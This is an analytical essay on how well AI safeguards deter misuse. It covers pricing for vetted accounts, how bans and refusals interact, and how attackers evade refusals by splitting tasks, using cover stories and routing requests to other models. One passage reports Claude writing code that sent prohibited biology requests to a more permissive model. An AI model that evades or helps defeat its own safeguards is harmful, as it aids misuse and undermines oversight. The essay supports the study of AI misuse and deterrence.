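There is some price evidence for the vetted accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic give security professionals. After the forum member who had lost interest in Fable 5 recommended these accounts, several others asked how to get them, and one claimed to have paid $500. A seller then advertised them at $140 and raised the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify any of this. The accounts discussed were for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No report seems to give a price for access to the restricted Mythos 5.

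A buyer who really paid $500 must have expected the account to be worth at least $500 more than the next best tool. If they thought there was an even chance of being cheated, they must have expected a working account to be worth at least $1,000 more. The $8 subscriptions to criminal chatbots provide no such evidence. The $500 price is therefore some of the better price evidence that safeguards keep something valuable from criminals, but it depends on one forum member's word and on a seller with an obvious reason to exaggerate demand. Okta encountered a similar seller who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service and claimed it would last longer than a hacked one, but the offer was a scam.

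An account that costs more to buy can cost less per successful session. Suppose a verified account sells for $600. The model refuses its requests less often, so 90% of sessions succeed, and the company expects it to ask about hacking, so each session carries only a 1% chance of a ban. Each success then costs an average of $6.67. If an ordinary account sells for $30 but has a 50% chance of a ban per session, and only 20% of sessions succeed, each success costs $75. Vetting protects the more permissive model only if the company also watches verified accounts closely. If closer monitoring raised the chance of a ban to 20% per session, each success with the $600 account would cost $133.

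### Bans compared with refusals

In theory, each attacker pays the full cost of their own bans, even when using a copied jailbreak. Resellers spread that cost by pooling accounts. The reseller that Okta examined had almost 900 users, so if one user's request for malware got a $10 account banned, the loss would be about a cent per user. The company would see the relay's address instead of the attacker's, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. A reseller could expel customers who get too many accounts banned, but the one selling API keys in ReliaQuest's report openly welcomed malicious use.

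Refusals and classifiers apply no matter who owns the account, and the discounts in the table are not evidence that any seller has defeated them. A buyer of cheap Claude access who wants prohibited help still needs a jailbreak, unless the account has special permissions. For example, Azure lets some approved customers loosen its filters or turn off abuse monitoring, and someone who steals one of their keys might benefit from those settings.

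Refusals also make bans more effective. Each refused request forces the attacker to try again, which gives the company more evidence and uses up another of the sessions the attacker gets before the account is banned. If better classifiers halved the success rate in the first example to 25%, and the extra failures doubled the ban rate to 20%, the cost per successful session would rise from $6 to $24, even if accounts stayed the same price. An attacker who needs a hundred successful sessions would then pay $2,400 instead of $600. But an attacker who needs only one answer and gets it on the first attempt pays at most $30 for the account, however quickly the company closes it afterwards.

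## What blocked attackers do next

When a model refuses a request, the attacker can give up, rephrase it, split it into parts or try another model. How much misuse a safeguard prevents depends on how often attackers give up or end up doing less harm. AI companies record some of these choices in their misuse reports. The most detailed, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most cases where a company recorded what followed a refusal, the attacker carried on, sometimes with a weaker model or a milder plan.

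### Rephrasing the request

An attacker in Iran spread free Claude accounts across 16 one-person organizations and used them to write malware and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the attacker split the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless, Anthropic's safeguards caught fewer of them. The attacker ended up with a program that recorded victims' keystrokes and screens. Anthropic saw Claude help build and test such tools but did not see it help run live attacks with them.

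A refusal rate of 90% means that the model refuses 90% of requests, not that 90% of attackers fail. An attacker who can keep asking may lose only time. Suppose a piece of malware has 20 components and the model refuses half of all requests for components, regardless of wording. The attacker needs about 40 requests instead of 20, but still finishes unless the company closes the account first.

Splitting a malicious project into ordinary-looking requests takes skill. When ChatGPT refused to write malicious programs for a group of Russian-speaking criminals, they asked for ordinary-looking components instead, according to OpenAI. They had to know which components they needed and how to fit them together. A novice doesn't know this, so the same refusal may stop a novice but only slow down an expert. The novice could get around this by asking a less guarded model to list the components.

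Some attackers get past a refusal with only a cover story. Gemini declined to help one attacker find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. The attacker sent one more message, claiming to be taking part in a security contest, and Gemini helped. Google saw the attacker use the same story for several weeks, for phishing and other work.

The suspected state-sponsored group that tried to break into roughly thirty organizations in 2025 combined both methods, posing as security testers and giving Claude small tasks that did not reveal their overall purpose. The group got into a few of its targets before Anthropic banned its accounts. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduces much of it.

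A more persistent team of engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had also built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the ban could stop further help but couldn't remove the software they already had.

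Refusals sometimes change an attacker's plan without ending it. A Russian operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. If the new version left out the names, the refusal may have protected those people even though the broadcasts continued. In another case, Claude refused to prepare a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese security unit. The refusal caused only a short delay, because the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

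### Going to another model

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, so it had plenty of alternatives to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't establish whether one of those models or a person wrote the final plan.

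The campaign attracted little attention. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had no likes or replies, and the videos had single-digit views. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

Campaigns that do get help from ChatGPT often fail too, so the refusal may not explain this failure. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT to produce comments and images. Most of their posts drew little or no response. If ChatGPT adds so little to a propaganda campaign, refusing to help prevents very little, whether or not the operators have another model.

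Switching can also be automatic. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

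Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator returned within days. The developer then wrote a test that failed if a prohibited biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. Their research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

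The developer had to build the fallback only once for all the scientists. The scientists lose the difference in quality between Claude and the competitor's model. Anthropic did not measure this difference, and it may be zero for some requests.

Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wanted to train its own models on leading American models' answers to hacking challenges. It first tried Fable, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on that model. Its employees were skilled and had access to hundreds of fraudulent accounts, but they still switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could continue the project with other models, which supports Timm and colleagues' argument for a minimum standard across all the leading developers.

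A blocked user may also have to use a weaker model. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas.

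Of these cases, this one gives the best evidence that a safeguard reduced the help someone got. The researcher kept working, but with models that can't perform expert-level biology. The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic can't see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model.

Criminals can also buy tools that someone else has built with a model's help. Anthropic (2025) described a seller in Britain who relied on Claude to build ransomware that the seller apparently couldn't have written alone. The kits cost $400 to $1,200. Buyers didn't need to send Claude any requests, so refusals and account bans couldn't stop them. A safeguard therefore has to stop the seller early, because anyone who has already bought a kit has a working copy.

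### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, studied AI misuse through 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and needed that time to build trust, she explained in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

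Both factions of the group used chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives. They had special units and organized training for this work, Juelich told AFP in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The training had included ways to get around safety filters since 2023, according to The Decoder. Members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, Arise News reports. Juelich has also described groups that switch accounts and keep coming back.

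Training lets the whole group use a wording that one member finds. Extremists elsewhere cooperate more loosely. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, which counters online threats, saw them share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions on Telegram.

Boko Haram probably didn't need to disguise some of its requests. After a trench stopped an assault on a military base, commanders asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over trenches. They supplied details such as the type of motorcycle and the distance, and got step-by-step instructions. In the attack that followed, eight riders made it across. A model would have little reason to refuse, since a stunt rider might ask the same question.

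The interviews show that refusals did not stop the group from using AI, but they don't show how many requests the models refused or how many plans the members dropped. The 27 people interviewed had left the group, had agreed to talk, and were relying on memory. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved in 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. If both are right, the members got past safeguards older than the classifiers Anthropic tested publicly in February 2025. They might find it harder to get help with explosives from a well-guarded model today.

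Some former members said the group had considered weapons capable of mass casualties, but Juelich found the group's use of AI remained conventional. Safeguards may have contributed to that, but a lack of materials, laboratories or interest may have too, and the interviews don't show which of these mattered.

### The attackers that companies never see

Companies learn about attackers by catching them. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used Claude to write malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The data is useful for learning what attackers want, but it covers only people who tried, got far enough to attract attention and were still using Claude when Anthropic acted.

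A hypothetical example shows why such data can't measure deterrence. Suppose a classifier refuses 100 attackers, and 30 of them keep trying. The company catches 20 of those 30. The other 70 leave, but the company doesn't know why:

| What the 100 attackers do | If most give up | If most switch |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 60 | 0 |
| Move to an open-weight model | 10 | 70 |
| Keep trying | 30 | 30 |
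| Number the company catches | 20 | 20 |

The company's records would be the same in both situations and would contain only persistent attackers, even though the safeguard stopped 60 people in the first and nobody in the second. The records also leave out anyone who expected a refusal and never opened an account. Counting those people would raise the estimate of deterrence if they gave up on the crime, but not if they went straight to another tool.

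The published cases are even less typical than the bans. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations for its September report, so it favours inventive and persistent attackers over those who gave up quickly. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead if the user had not come back for help with editing, and a more careful user would have appeared to have given up.

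Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may also choose open-weight models because no company is watching. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the 2025 espionage campaign that it can see only how people use Claude. An annotated copy of that report on mbgsec (2025) calls Anthropic's safeguards "just a nuisance at best" and says attackers have plenty of Chinese models to choose from. That objection is reasonable, but these attackers still chose Claude, perhaps because they thought it was better than the alternatives or because it was the tool they knew. OpenAI could not determine why the Chinese propagandists in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT instead of a Chinese model.

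Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos-class models in the operations it described, except in one case of copying a model's abilities. The models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, so we would expect few cases anyway. An attacker with a very good jailbreak might also have escaped notice.

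Some criminals do want the strongest models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days in the process. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal meanwhile continued other attacks using API keys stolen from one of the victims.

### What happens when other targets become harder

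Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, usually after somebody installed locks, lights or cameras. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which yielded 574 observations. Crime appeared to move elsewhere in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of totals, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected target.

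These results show that blocked offenders do not always find another way to commit a crime. Many are not very determined, and the next target may be farther away, riskier or unfamiliar. The 26% is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, not the share of crimes that moved, so it does not estimate how many blocked attackers switch to another AI model.

Car theft is a closer comparison. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues compared the effects of steering locks in two countries. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars. West Germany had required them on all cars in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. A thief who wants any car can easily take an unprotected one instead of a protected one. Someone who wants an AI model to write a phishing email is in much the same position as long as one leading company's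 safeguards remain weak.

Displacement is easier with software than it was for the car thieves. A thief who can defeat a steering lock still has to visit each car, but a jailbreak can reach thousands of people within a day. The developer of the chikungunya platform made switching models automatic. Britain's unprotected cars also wore out and were scrapped, so nearly every car on the road gradually came to have a lock. An uncensored model keeps working, although it falls behind newer ones.

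The comparison holds better for people who use a chatbot casually. They may not know where to find an uncensored model or have a computer that can run one, and a refusal may be enough to make them drop a bad idea. It also holds for tasks that only the best models can do, because attackers can't get the same result from a model with weaker safeguards.

### How to measure deterrence

A company could compare misuse before and after it changes a classifier. It would need to count misuse the same way both times, because a better classifier also detects more attempts, which could make misuse seem to rise when it has fallen. A search Anthropic has already done could serve as a starting point. It covered 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research projects in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating the search after a change to the classifiers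 would show whether the number of worrying projects on Claude had fallen.

The company would need data from its rivals to find out where the missing users went. Suppose attempts to write malware with the company's model fall from 1,000 a month to 400 after a change, while a rival detects 250 more than usual. At most 350 attempts have disappeared. If the rival detects only half of the misuse, the real increase there is 500, and at most 100 have disappeared. Even those 100 may have moved to open-weight models, where nobody can count them.

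Companies already share some of the information this would require. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about an actor who had returned to its platform. OpenAI has also confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the one Anthropic described in a threat report, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier ban.

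These examples include only people who came back, and calculating a return rate also requires the number who didn't. Ten known returns would suggest that bans hardly work if there had been 20 bans, but would be encouraging if there had been 2,000. A company would also miss some returns. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, discard them and reach models through services that hide their identity.

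Random assignment would give stronger evidence about which responses work. For minor fraud, a company could immediately ban a random half of the accounts it catches and restrict the other half to a weaker model, then compare how many of the same people return and what they try next. Neither group would be left unchecked. Relaxing protection against biological weapons for an experiment would be indefensible, so this method can't cover the cases that matter most.

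Researchers have measured deterrence more directly for another kind of cybercrime. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, examined police action against websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee. It used five years of attack measurements, so attacks by customers who switched websites were still counted. After the FBI seized a group of these websites in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Microsoft's figure for the fall in sign-ups after it acted against Storm-1152 doesn't cover what the group's customers did elsewhere, so it can't show a similar overall drop.

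An AI version of the study would count phishing websites, new malware or reported frauds before and after a sudden change in what models would do. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was sudden enough, but the model had been out for only three days, so few criminals can have come to depend on it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the Davinci models in January 2024 was a better opportunity because it disabled three of the criminal services that Lin, Cui and colleagues had tested. Anyone already tracking the phishing emails or malware from those services could have checked whether the same customers soon produced as much with other tools.
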